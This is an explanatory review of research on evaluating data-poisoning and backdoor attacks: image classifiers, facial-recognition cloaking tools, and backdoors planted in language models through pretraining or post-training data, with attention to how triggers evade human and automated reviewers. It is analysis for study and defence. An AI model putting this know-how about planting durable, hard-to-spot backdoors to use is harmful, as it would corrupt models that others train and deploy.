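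Xu and colleagues show the same problem among individual targets. Their 78.94% success rate for gradient matching is an average over 900 pairs, each combining an airplane image with a wrong label, with eight victim models per pair.

Few pairs had a success rate near the average. The attack succeeded in all eight trainings for 58.67% of the pairs and in three or fewer for 17.44%. An attack with a true success rate of 90% would succeed all eight times in 43% of cases, so eight successes don't prove that an attack always works. But if every pair had a true rate near 79%, only about 15% would succeed all eight times, so the pairs clearly differ in difficulty.

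Xu and colleagues then tried to predict this difficulty without running any attacks. Their simplest measure is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the share of checks in which clean models classify the target correctly during training:

> EPA = (1 / MN) Σₘ Σₙ [f(z; θₘₙ) = y].

Here f(z; θ) is the label that a network with weights θ gives to the target z, and y is the correct label. The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. M is the number of networks, each with a different random start, and N is the number of epochs. For CIFAR-10, M was 100 and N was 40, so each image was checked 4,000 times. An image with a low EPA is probably near a boundary between classes, where a few poisons could push it into another class.

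EPA does not depend on which wrong label the attacker wants. The poisoning distance δ does. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the target when it carries the attacker's label a. Then:

> δ = the smallest η > 0 for which f(z; θ − ηg) = a.

Xu and colleagues use binary search to estimate how far a clean model's weights must move, in a single step, to produce the wrong label. The search takes 1.3 seconds for all nine labels on one network. It finds the smallest such step only if longer steps also produce the wrong label.

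The budget lower bound τ starts from the weights θ′ that this step produces:

> τ = max(⟨θ′, G⟩ / K, 0),

where ⟨θ′, G⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors, G is the average gradient of the clean data at θ′, and K depends only on the number of classes. Training can settle at θ′ only if the poisons cancel the pull of the clean data. One example can contribute only so much to this, so the poisons must make up at least a share τ of the data. The name promises more than the formula gives. Many other weight settings also misclassify the target, and an attacker might reach one of them with fewer poisons.

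### How well the measures predict difficulty

At its extremes, EPA separates hard targets from easy ones well on CIFAR-10. Among airplanes, gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 images with the highest EPA and 93.83% on the 50 with the lowest. The low-EPA group may include some wrong labels that clean models already gave, because Xu and colleagues describe removing such labels only for their comparison of wrong labels.

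EPA also showed differences in vulnerability that the finished model's confidence did not. In a test of attacks meant to get airplanes classified as birds, two groups of images both had a final confidence above 99.8% in the correct label. The attacks succeeded 46.8% of the time on the group with an average EPA of 0.9955, and 90.5% of the time on the group with an average EPA of 0.9249.

EPA is much less useful for ordinary targets. Across 200 random airplanes, its correlation with the ASR was −0.144 for gradient matching and −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope, so a linear relationship explains about 2% and 26% of the variation. The dominant prediction score, a version of EPA that needs no correct labels, measures how often clean models give their most common label. Its correlation with the ASR for gradient matching was −0.095, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 200 images. Xu and colleagues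 nevertheless call it a reliable substitute for EPA.

They also report that EPA fails on TinyImageNet, where some low-EPA images were harder to poison than high-EPA ones. They attribute this to noisy training with only 500 images per class. But they trained eight times per image and every success rate is a multiple of 1/32, so each group probably contained only four images, which is too few to tell whether EPA fails there.

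Xu and colleagues tested δ and τ by comparing the easiest and hardest wrong labels within each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Each measure ranked the two labels correctly for eight classes. Random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time. Xu and colleagues explain the errors by noting that the two labels differ little in ASR for cats and dogs. This doesn't explain horses, where the ASRs were 69% and 87% and both measures ranked the labels incorrectly. Within groups of similar EPA, though, sorting images by δ or τ separated high from low success rates better than sorting by EPA did.

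### Hardest or easiest targets

Xu and colleagues conclude that evaluations should report the ASR on the hardest targets, those with the highest EPA, because security guarantees concern the worst case. But the worst case for a defender is the easiest target, because an attacker who is free to choose would pick it. Attackers have that freedom if they want to show that a model can be made to fail, or if they have many photographs to choose from.

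Following this logic, they advise defenders to protect the images with the lowest EPA first. They acknowledge that attackers could also use the measures to find easy targets, but they consider the added risk small because an attacker could already find such targets by running many attacks.

An attacker with a fixed target can't switch to an easier one. If the attacker needs one particular bag to pass a security scanner, the success rate on other bags matters only if they are about as difficult. The model will classify many such targets consistently, and for these an average that includes easy cases overstates the threat. The hardest targets are also useful for comparing methods when the average success rate is close to 100%. An attacker with a fixed target may still be free to choose which wrong label the model assigns, and should then be scored on the easiest label for that target.

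| Question | Score that answers it |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker hit this particular target? | Share of repeated trainings that succeed on it |
| How does the attack do on a target picked without regard to difficulty? | Average over random targets and classes |
| What can an attacker who chooses the target achieve? | ASR on targets that clean models mark as easy |
| Does the attack work on images the model classifies consistently? | ASR on the targets with the highest EPA |
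| How often does a backdoor work? | Share of triggered inputs from other classes, next to the clean model's score |

Researchers who pick easy targets by their past success rates should retest them in new training runs, because some will have had high rates by luck. A histogram of success rates over random targets would show the typical rate and how much it varies between targets.

The hardest-target results are also less reassuring than the paper's title suggests. Airplanes were the most resistant class, yet nearly half of the attempts against the hardest 50 succeeded. Against ten high-EPA dogs, the attack succeeded 96% of the time with a 1% budget and 26% of the time with a 0.1% budget (50 poisons). All of these results assume a white-box attacker.

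### Scoring generated text

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the classifier outputs the label the attacker chose. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that generated text has no equally clear test. A language model can answer in countless ways, and whether an answer is harmful or breaks the developer's rules is partly a matter of opinion.

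Narrower language tasks have standard scores. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) lists exact match for question answering, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries. These scores compare the model's output with a reference text, and researchers mostly use them to check that a backdoored model still works on clean inputs. An attacker who wants misinformation or harmful advice has no single reference text to match.

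Some researchers choose attack behaviors that are easy to check. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues used perplexity to detect gibberish. This works for an attack that produces random tokens, but it could miss a model that repeats one word forever, since repetition is easy to predict. For an attack that switches the model from English to German, they measured how often the model changed language after the trigger. They also measured how often it stayed in English without the trigger, and after a phrase that resembled the trigger. The last test shows whether the backdoor responds only to the exact trigger or also to similar phrases.

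For harmful requests, they used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the poisoned model had complied. Rando and colleagues describe several weaknesses of such judges. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even when its content is harmless. An attack may also fool both the judge and the model. And if a defense filters outputs much as the judge does, it will score well even where both are wrong.

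Controls are harder too. Rando and colleagues point out that a clean baseline requires a second training run, which can cost millions of dollars for a large model. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned model's output with and without the trigger. That comparison alone can't rule out that an odd string such as `<SUDO>` would also disrupt a clean model. Their runs with 100 poisoned documents are evidence against this, because the trigger had no comparable effect on those models.

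Small numbers of runs are as much of a problem here as for images. The pretraining curves show the average of three runs, with a band from the lowest to the highest. If the runs are independent, a fourth would have a 50% chance of falling outside that band. The fine-tuning plots highlight the median of five runs, which can stay high even if two of them fail completely. A developer usually trains the final model once, so the share of runs that fail matters to an attacker.

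The number of attempts per prompt can greatly change a score. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a score of 20%, which is the share of prompts on which the backdoor fired at least once in 32 attempts. The average rate per attempt could be anywhere from 0.6%, if the backdoor fired once on each of those prompts, to 20%, if it fired every time.

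## Experiments on what the attacker knows and when the attacker acts

An attack's success rate also depends on what the experimenters let the attacker know. An attacker who wants the parrot classified as a dog could use knowledge of the victim's training data, its architecture, its training procedure (the optimizer, the augmentation and the number of epochs) and the exact photograph the model will classify. An outsider can often guess the architecture, since many developers choose from a few public ones, and still not know which photograph of the parrot the model will classify. The terms "white-box" and "black-box" don't distinguish between these kinds of knowledge.

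An attacker usually puts poisons online before the victim has chosen a network, and cannot revise copies that the victim has already collected. An experiment that tunes poisons on the victim's own trained network therefore gives the attacker information that often wouldn't exist yet.

### The FAIL framework

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, found that researchers used "black-box" for attackers with quite different knowledge. In one paper the attacker knew every feature that the victim's model used, and in another only the raw data. They proposed describing an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

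- Features: the parts of each example that the attacker can read, such as the permissions an app requests.
- Algorithm: what the attacker knows about the victim's learning method and its settings.
- Instances: the training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: the features the attacker can change.

A commercial malware detector might use a public architecture, private training data, and a mix of well-known features and secret ones, such as a program's reputation score. An attacker would then have close to white-box knowledge of some parts of the detector and close to black-box knowledge of others.

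The framework groups architecture and training procedure under "algorithm". It has no dimension for the target, because Suciu and colleagues assume the attacker can always read the target's features.

StingRay is a targeted clean-label attack built to test the framework. The attacker looks for training examples that already have the desired label and resemble the target, copies some of the target's features into them, and repeats this until a surrogate model misclassifies the target or the budget runs out. For images, the attacker changes pixels to bring the poison's features in a middle layer closer to the target's, much as in feature collision.

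One victim was a CIFAR-10 classifier, attacked with up to 64 poisons for each of 100 targets. The other was Drebin, a linear classifier that detects malicious Android apps using 545,333 yes-or-no features. The attacker adds some of a malicious app's features to as many as 425 harmless apps, so that a detector trained on them will let the malicious app through. The experiments included 1,717 of these attacks on Drebin.

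In the table, the expected rate is the share of attacks that worked on the attacker's surrogate. The actual rate is the share that also worked on the victim. It counts only attacks that worked on the surrogate because the attacker releases only poisons that seem to work. Ranges cover tests that applied the same limit to different degrees.

| Limit on the attacker | Images, expected | Images, actual | Malware, expected | Malware, actual |
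|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Some features unknown | 84–87% | 63–71% | 77–79% | 3–12% |
| Different algorithm or settings | 75–83% | 65–67% | 38–42% | 33–35% |
| Only part of the victim's training data | 73% | 68% | 69% | 27% |
| Different examples of the same kind | 70–82% | 62–69% | 36–53% | 21–29% |
| Some features unchangeable | 80–83% | 70–78% | 32% | 32% |

Not knowing all the features reduced the malware attack's success the most. An attacker who knew 20% of the features would have expected a 79% success rate but achieved 3%. Having the victim's training data also helped. The attack succeeded 27% of the time with 8,514 of the apps that the victim trained on, while an attacker with other apps needed 43,865 of them to do about as well. Suciu and colleagues suggest that a poison works together with the original example it came from, so it is less effective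 if that example is missing from the victim's training set.

The image results hardly changed. With 100 targets, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so chance could explain most of the differences from the 70% result for the attacker with full knowledge. Chance could also explain the 78% result for an attacker who could change only three-quarters of each image, although Suciu and colleagues take that result as a sign that limited leverage can make poisons stronger.

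The features may explain part of the contrast between images and malware. Suciu and colleagues hid image features by cropping the edges of the photographs, but the middle usually contains most of what a classifier needs. In Drebin, each feature is a separate fact about an app, and the attacker cannot learn the detector's weight for a feature missing from the surrogate.

Timing is another possible explanation. The experimenters trained the Drebin victim from scratch on the poisoned data, but the image victim was an already trained network that they updated with batches containing poisons until the attack appeared to work or the poisons ran out. They tried batches of 32 examples with 4, 16 or 32 poisons and kept whichever share worked best. Such an attacker acts last and controls part of the training procedure, and none of the limits in the table removes that advantage.

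Even the white-box attacker on images expected a 78% success rate but achieved 70%. Suciu and colleagues traced the gap to software that processes the training examples in a different order from run to run, so a victim could undo some attacks by repeating the training.

Leverage mattered more in two other tests, in which the attacker knew everything about the model. One model used Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software flaws would be exploited. The attacker, who could post tweets but not edit the databases, succeeded 6% of the time. The other model predicted data breaches, partly from blacklists of misbehaving computers. The attack succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario and 5% in another where the attacker could influence fewer blacklist features.

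### Unknown architectures and flipped targets

In their re-tests at Maryland, Schwarzschild and colleagues separately varied what the attacker knew about the architecture and about the target. In the architecture test, they crafted poisons on the original network and trained a different network on them. In the target test, the victim classified a mirror image of the photograph the attacker had used.

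| Attack | Original conditions | Unknown architecture | Flipped target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 4% | 7% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 16% | 40% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 2% | not tested |

The architecture column mixes the effect of attacking a model the attack was not tuned for with the effect of that model's own vulnerability. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) names the target model's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity as the two main influences on whether an attack transfers. In the Maryland test, the victim for feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor was a ResNet-18, which may be harder to poison than the small networks in the original tests.

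The re-tests allow a partial check on this. In the earlier experiment with ResNet-18 as the victim, the attacker apparently also crafted the poisons on a ResNet-18. Feature collision scored 4% there too, so knowing the architecture did not help the attacker, and the whole fall from 92% could come from the sturdier network. The hidden-trigger backdoor scored 18% when the attacker knew the network and 2% otherwise, so most of its fall also came from the change of network and a smaller part from the missing knowledge. For convex polytope, the victim changed from a ResNet-18 to a MobileNetV2, and there is no matching test in which the attacker knew the victim was a MobileNetV2.

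Schwarzschild and colleagues treat the flipped image as a mild change, so they expect attacks to do no better on a new photograph. That may not always hold, because the networks in the two original setups were trained without augmentation and so never learned to treat mirror images alike. Such a network could process a second photograph from nearly the same angle more like the original than it does the mirror image. Still, a targeted attack that needs the exact pixels in advance would be of little use against a physical object, and feature collision comes close to needing them.

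### Crafting on several networks

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can craft poisons on several architectures at once. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried this in their CIFAR-10 transfer-learning setup. The table gives success rates against networks other than the one supplied to the attacker.

| Poisons | Feature collision, one network | Feature collision, several | Convex polytope, one network | Convex polytope, several |
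|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 19.5% | 8% | 22% |
| 100 | 5% | 33% | 2.5% | 28% |
| 250 | 17% | 69% | 5% | 37% |

With 250 poisons, using several networks raised feature collision's score from 17% to 69%. It lowered the white-box score from 93% to 79%, a small loss for an attacker who doesn't know which network to expect.

The attack reached 69% with a very large budget, as many poisons as one class has images, but only 19.5% with 50 poisons, the smallest budget in this comparison. Schwarzschild and colleagues also do not list the networks they used to craft the poisons. If the victim's architecture was among them, the 69% doesn't show how well the poisons transfer to an unfamiliar architecture, which is also the weakness of the 41% for gradient matching on the Maryland benchmark. Even so, an attacker can craft poisons using the common architectures, so keeping the architecture secret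 probably protects a victim less than the single-network scores suggest.

### Who moves first

In the usual clean-label experiment, each side moves once. The attacker alters the data, the victim trains on it, and the experimenters check the result. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that this static game leaves out what happens next. In their dynamic version, the attacker releases new data in every round, while the victim keeps everything from earlier rounds and can change the training method at any time.

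Their example reverses the usual roles. The attackers are people who alter photographs of themselves before posting them, and the victim is a company that scrapes the photographs to train a face-recognition model. An attacker succeeds if the model gives the wrong name for an unaltered photograph of them taken later, and the altered photographs still look like the originals.

Suppose a user posts altered photographs in round 3, and a training method that defeats this alteration appears in round 7. The company can train on the photographs it had collected by round 3 and ignore later ones, so better alterations in rounds 4 to 7 don't help the user. The original alteration has to defeat every training method invented while the user's face stays recognizable.

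Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two public tools, Fawkes and LowKey, using over 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads. The facial recognition model used a fixed pre-trained network to turn photographs into features, and gave each new photograph the name attached to the training photograph with the closest features. In each test, the researchers altered all of one celebrity's training photographs and measured how often the model failed to recognize that person in unaltered ones. They did this for 20 celebrities and averaged the error rates.

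A network called WebFace misidentified the tools' users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people who had altered nothing. The team then let the company adapt by running the tools on photographs of half the celebrities and fine-tuning WebFace to give the altered and unaltered versions the same name. After this, WebFace misidentified the tools' users no more often than anyone else. The company had to be able to run the tools but did not need to know how they worked inside.

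A company that knew nothing about the tools could wait for better networks. The 2020 version of Fawkes raised errors substantially only against WebFace, which its developers had used as their surrogate. The April 2021 version caused a 100% error rate on its new surrogate, Celeb1M, and also worked against several established networks. It failed against MagFace, a newer face-recognition network, and against a copy of OpenAI's general image model CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had fine-tuned on faces. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against the fine-tuned CLIP.

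The release dates support the argument less well than the paper suggests. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before the version of Fawkes that failed against it and two months after LowKey, which worked against it. CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. These results show that the tools can fail against networks their developers had not planned for, which will often include new ones, but they don't isolate the effect of time.

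A side experiment on ordinary photographs gives better evidence about whether alterations still work on newer networks. The team tuned alterations on four networks that were state of the art in 2015. The altered images fooled other networks of the period but had almost no effect on much later ones. The team altered test images rather than poisoning training data, but both this experiment and the face tools rely on alterations carrying over from one network to another.

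Users could not regain protection by switching tools. When half of a person's photographs carried the old Fawkes alteration and half the new one, Celeb1M's error rate was 6%, compared with 100% when all of them carried the new one. A single unaltered photograph also weakened the protection considerably. The company could also use only photographs from before the first of these tools existed.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments have limits. They used curated datasets with only one person resisting at a time, which may favor the company. They also counted only the model's top guess, which favors the user, because police could work from a list of 50 candidates.

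### How far the argument carries

The argument is strongest for someone who needs the attack to keep working, such as a user of Fawkes, who loses protection as soon as one later model recognizes them. It is weaker for a saboteur who wants to get one bag past a scanner, because only the model in use that day has to fail.

Going back to old data is also unusually easy for face recognition. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that a model trained on photographs of a person at 20 can still recognize them at 30. But a malware detector trained only on ten-year-old apps would miss most current malware, and a language model needs recent text. Developers of both have to keep accepting new data, some of which may contain new poisons.

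The company in the experiment could adapt by fine-tuning on examples of the attack because the tools were public. If an attacker keeps the method private, the victim won't have those examples. A victim who has kept the data can still wait for a better network, since that requires no knowledge of the attack.

Better networks also don't weaken all poisons equally. Alterations like those of Fawkes, like feature collision and convex polytope poisons, are tied to particular networks, but any capable network could learn to associate a plain trigger with a wrong label. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, the same kind of poisoned document worked on models of four sizes. We shouldn't expect progress in model design to remove backdoors of this kind.

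Moving first can even help an attacker who poisons a public dataset, because the poisons stay there and every developer who later trains on it gives the attacker another attempt. With a backdoor, the attacker also gets a second move, because they choose when and in which images to show the trigger. For attacks that alter only test inputs, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that the attacker has the advantage, since the defender must commit to a model before the attacker chooses the input.

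### Limits on when an attacker can alter data

Counting poisons ignores when the attacker could add them. Wang and Feizi propose limiting how early an attacker can start altering data and how long they can continue. Suppose a developer has collected data every month for five years and an attacker was active for two of those months. If the developer trained a separate model on each month's data, the attacker could corrupt at most two of the 60 models, however many poisons they added. If the developer also knows that no attack could have begun more than six months ago, the first 54 months are clean, though both conclusions require reliable dates.

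Suciu and colleagues tested an older defense that relies on the same idea. It trains small models on data from separate periods and lets them vote on which training examples look suspicious. On the data-breach predictor, this corrected 55% of the errors StingRay caused, while the classifier kept 91% of its normal performance. On the software-exploit predictor, it found the poisoned examples but also rejected so much good data that performance fell to 33% of normal. They could not run it on CIFAR-10 because the images have no reliable dates.

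In settings that limit duration, the attacker still cannot watch the model and respond. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, call Wang and Feizi's setting the closest to their own, but note that its attacker poisons an existing dataset all at once. They study online learning, in which a model updates after every new example and the attacker sees each update before choosing the next poison. A company that keeps adjusting a chatbot to user feedback faces roughly this situation.

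Their simplest example estimates the average of a stream of numbers. After receiving a number z, the learner changes its estimate θ to:

> θ′ = (1 − η − ησ)θ + ηz,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the strength of a pull toward zero. A share ε of the numbers comes from the attacker, who may send anything within a fixed range. If the attacker always sends the same number R and the true average is μ, the estimate settles on average at:

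> ((1 − ε)μ + εR) / (1 + σ).

A larger σ reduces the attacker's contribution, but it shrinks the true average by the same factor, so the learner gives up accuracy for robustness.

An attacker who sees the current estimate θ can do more damage than one who must fix the sequence of poisoned values in advance. If the true average is zero and the attacker wants a large squared error, they can send a high number whenever θ is above zero and a low one whenever it is below, so that each poisoned value adds to the existing error. A sequence fixed in advance would sometimes push the estimate back toward zero.

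Bose and colleagues derive a limit on the damage that any such attacker can do on average over a long run. Let ℓ(θ) be the damage when the estimate is θ, and let λ be any function of θ that the defender chooses. The average damage is at most:

> the largest value of E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ),

taken over every estimate θ and every poison the attacker may send, where E is the expected value after the next update. The terms with λ measure how much λ changes from one step to the next. Over a long run these changes cancel out, which leaves only the damage. A well-chosen λ gives a tight limit, and a bad one gives a limit that is true but useless.

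The formula applies to any update rule, but Bose and colleagues could compute useful limits only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers with two classes. They also let the attacker see all of training. They concede that this may seem unrealistic but argue that a guarantee should cover the worst case. The result therefore bounds the possible damage but does not estimate how much an outsider with partial information would do. An online learner that keeps only its current estimate also cannot return to old data with a new method, which was the face-recognition company's best option.

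### Whether poisons survive later training of language models

An attacker who poisons one stage of a language model's training usually has no control over the next. After pretraining comes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good answers, and then preference learning. Customers may fine-tune the finished model again or put worked examples in their prompts. He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that this lack of control makes poisoning much harder than most experiments suggest.

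He and colleagues argue in a position paper that preference learning can overwrite poisons from instruction tuning, and that worked examples in a prompt can also counteract them. They base this on earlier studies rather than a new experiment. Separately, they doubt that attackers can usually access the data.

Results are mixed on whether backdoors survive later training. Later clean training removed most or all of the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* and in the language-switching tests by Souly and colleagues, but backdoors partly survived in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

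Part of the disagreement probably comes from the data used in the later stages. The clean examples in the language-switching tests directly opposed the backdoor, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted would include such examples only by chance. Backdoors may therefore be more durable than these tests suggest. Poisons that change the model's everyday behavior should be less durable, because ordinary training data constantly contradicts them.

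The stage the attacker poisons should matter as well. Poisons in the pretraining data have to survive all later training, whereas poisons in the preference data face little further training. A fair comparison would require planting the same behavior with the same number of examples at each stage, completing the rest of the training without any knowledge of the attack, and measuring the backdoor after every stage. The experiments so far differ in model, behavior and budget, so their survival rates cannot show which stage is most vulnerable.

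## Tests of whether poisoned data can be noticed

A poisoning attack can work only if the poisons stay in the data until the victim trains on it. Papers often call their attacks "stealthy", "invisible" or "clean-label", which can mean that a person cannot see the change, that the label looks right, or that an automated detector does not flag the item. An attack can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two.

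*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) introduced a backdoor whose trigger is a slight bend in the whole image. The bend is hard to see, but the attacker also mislabels the bent training images. A reviewer who saw a truck labeled "airplane" would object to the label even without noticing the bend. Feature collision keeps the original label but can visibly distort the image. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a photograph of a cat that the attack made unrecognizable.

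Papers on text often use tests of something else as evidence that people would not notice the poison. For *Kallima* (2022), five annotators labeled 60 shuffled poisons, and their labels matched the assigned labels far more often for clean-label poisons than for dirty-label ones. This tests whether the label fits the text, not whether anyone would notice the trigger. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) reports a similar check on 300 poisons and treats the good result as a sign that the attack evades human inspection, although a correctly labeled text can still contain a strange phrase. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) sets out to measure whether people would perceive the triggers, but reports perplexity and grammatical errors, which software calculates.

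Automated measures of text quality can be misleading about whether people will notice poisoned data. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) compared four attacks on movie reviews. An attack that inserts the phrase "I watch this 3D movie" into the middle of a sentence got the best score on an automated measure of paraphrase quality, but human reviewers caught it more often than any of the others.

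### What a pixel bound guarantees

A bound of ε = 8 lets each pixel change by up to about 3% of the brightness scale, but it does not limit how many pixels change or what pattern the changes form. People notice a regular pattern on a plain background, such as sky, more easily than the same change in grass. Schwarzschild and colleagues took the value of 8 from research on attacks that alter test images, where it is a common convention rather than a measured limit of human vision.

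Xu and Koffas (2025) write in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that a small ε "guarantees the imperceptibility of the backdoor trigger". They set ε to 8 for two datasets and 16 for a third, and call the changes imperceptible in each case.

Other measures compare the whole poison with the original image. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel:

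> PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE).

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Brightening every pixel of a 32×32 image by 8 levels gives a PSNR of 30.1 decibels, and so does changing only a 3×3 patch by 85 levels. Few people would notice the brightening without the original beside it, but a patch that differs from its surroundings by a third of the brightness scale could be obvious.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images x and p in small windows:

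> SSIM = (2μₓμₚ + c₁)(2σₓₚ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μₚ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σₚ² + c₂)].

Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ² is the variance, σₓₚ is the covariance of the two images, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. Identical windows score 1. Uniform brightening lowers SSIM less than noise does, because noise disturbs the pattern within each window.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by passing them through a pre-trained network and measuring the distance between their features, with weights fitted to people's judgments of similarity. A lower score means the images are more alike. LPIPS may be a poor guide to feature-collision poisons, because they are designed to change a network's features while keeping the picture much the same.

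All three measures compare an image with its original, but a reviewer of scraped data doesn't have the original and has to judge from one image whether it looks odd. Slightly bending an image can change pixels a great deal along the edges of an object and still leave the picture looking natural.

### Tighter bounds and smaller patches

Schwarzschild and colleagues found visible distortion in poisons that had been presented as clean-label. The original attacks had set loose limits on pixel changes, or none. When the team repeated the experiments with a limit of ε = 8, two of the four attacks nearly stopped working.

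| Attack | Original limit on each pixel | Original success rate | Success rate with ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | None | 92% | 7% |
| Convex polytope | 25.5 | 88% | 80% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 16 | 86% | 10% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 16 | 69% | 59% |

With 100 trials per result, chance could explain the last attack's fall and convex polytope's. (The paper's appendix says that the hidden-trigger result did not change because its baseline already used ε = 8, but the paper elsewhere gives that baseline as 16, and the success rate did change.)

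Feature collision probably became so much less effective because it relied partly on visible distortion. Its 30% overlay of the target can change a pixel by up to 76 levels, far more than a bound of 8 allows.

Convex polytope's 80% shows that a targeted attack can succeed within a tight bound, but only under the original conditions.

The size of a backdoor's patch involves the same tradeoff between success and visibility. On 32×32 images, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured these success rates:

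| Patch size | Share of the image | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.9% | 86% | 20% |
| 5×5 | 2.4% | 97% | 33% |
| 8×8 | 6.3% | 100% | 69% |

Someone reviewing the training data could find the patch in the clean-label backdoor but not in the hidden-trigger backdoor, which keeps the patch out of that data. In both attacks, a larger patch is easier to spot for someone monitoring the deployed model's inputs. A paper that calls a trigger invisible should specify which of these observers would miss it.

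### Studies with human reviewers

Few studies have tested whether people notice poisoned data. Besides Nguyen and Tran, You and Lowd, and *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, two recent papers report such tests. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) covers text triggers, and *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers poisoned images made by an image generator.

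| Study | Task | Share altered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran | 40 people judged whether traffic signs were genuine | 50% | Missed 38.6% of bent images and flagged 17.4% of clean ones |
| *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* | 3 people judged whether 200 texts were human- or machine-written | 20% | Did worst on this attack's poisons among those compared |
| You and Lowd | People looked for poisons on pages with 10 poisoned and 10 clean texts | 50% | Missed 22% to 64% of the poisons, depending on the attack |
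| *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* | 34 students picked the triggered text out of five | 20% | 97.1% found one sentence trigger; fewer than 20% found two topic triggers |
| Xiang and colleagues | 20 briefed people picked the poisoned image out of five | 20% | Did no better than guessing |

Nguyen and Tran took 25 photographs of traffic signs, made an altered copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. They explained each attack to the participants and collected 2,000 answers per method. Participants missed 8.7% of images with a patch and under 3% of those with stripes, a fake reflection or a second image blended in. Bent images were much harder to spot, but participants still caught 61.4% of them, so the paper's conclusion that people cannot detect them is too strong.

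The test may have made the task too easy, since participants saw each sign both with and without the bend. Nguyen and Tran don't report how long people looked. Participants judged only whether the picture was genuine, so the result doesn't show whether a data reviewer would notice the wrong labels. The paper's threat model has no such reviewer, because the attacker trains the network and delivers it finished. The relevant observer is someone who sees a bent traffic sign after the victim has deployed the model.

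In the study by You and Lowd, reviewers missed 22% of the poisons with the inserted phrase and 64% of those with the pair's own trigger, a casual writing style. The second figure is hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms, which Nguyen and Tran's results include. A reviewer who flagged half the texts at random would miss 50% of the poisons, and one who flagged nothing would miss all of them.

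The 34 students' results depended heavily on the kind of trigger. For one sentence-level trigger, 33 of the 34 picked the right text. For two backdoors triggered by a topic, they scored below the 20% expected from guessing. With 34 answers, the standard error at 20% is about 7 percentage points, so a score slightly below 20% may be chance, or the triggered text may have read more naturally than the clean ones. There is little reason to expect a topic to look suspicious in a single text, because ordinary texts have topics too.

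Xiang and colleagues put the trigger into the generator's internal representation of an image, before it becomes pixels. They suggest that triggers are harder to find in generated images because those images already contain small flaws. A reviewer who sees a strange texture can't tell whether it came from an attacker or the generator. Their result is therefore about generated training data and may not hold for ordinary photographs.

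### What a sound test needs

The test must include unaltered items, because otherwise a reviewer who flags everything gets a perfect score. These items should match the poisons in source and quality. If the poisons came from a generator and the unaltered items came from a camera, reviewers might only be detecting the generator's output. The test of human- and machine-written text has a related problem, because a reviewer can correctly identify a text as machine-written without suspecting an attack, and much harmless training text is now also machine-written.

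A paper should test a realistic proportion of poisons, or at least show what its error rates imply at one. Suppose reviewers with the error rates from the traffic-sign study inspect 10,000 images, of which 1% are poisons. They would flag 61 of the 100 poisons and about 1,720 clean images, so only 3.4% of the flagged images would be poisons. This assumes that reviewers stay as alert when poisons are rare, which is probably untrue, since someone who knows that half the images are altered has a reason to keep looking.

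A failure to find poisons is more convincing when reviewers have been told what the trigger looks like, because ordinary reviewers will almost certainly miss a trigger that briefed reviewers miss. If only unbriefed reviewers miss it, a one-page warning might be enough to stop the attack. A study could use both groups, since the unbriefed one is closer to routine data cleaning. It should also show each item with its label, limit viewing time to what a data-cleaning job would allow, and report results by person and by image. The 1,000 judgments of bent images in the traffic-sign study came from only 25 photographs, so they are weaker evidence about other photographs than the same number of judgments spread over more photographs would be.

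### Input, feature and parameter space

Automated defenses can look in places that people can't. Xu and Koffas distinguish three:

- Input space is the image or text itself. Both human reviewers and programs that search for odd patterns work here.
- Feature space is the network's internal representation of each input. Triggered images often form a separate cluster there, even when they look normal.
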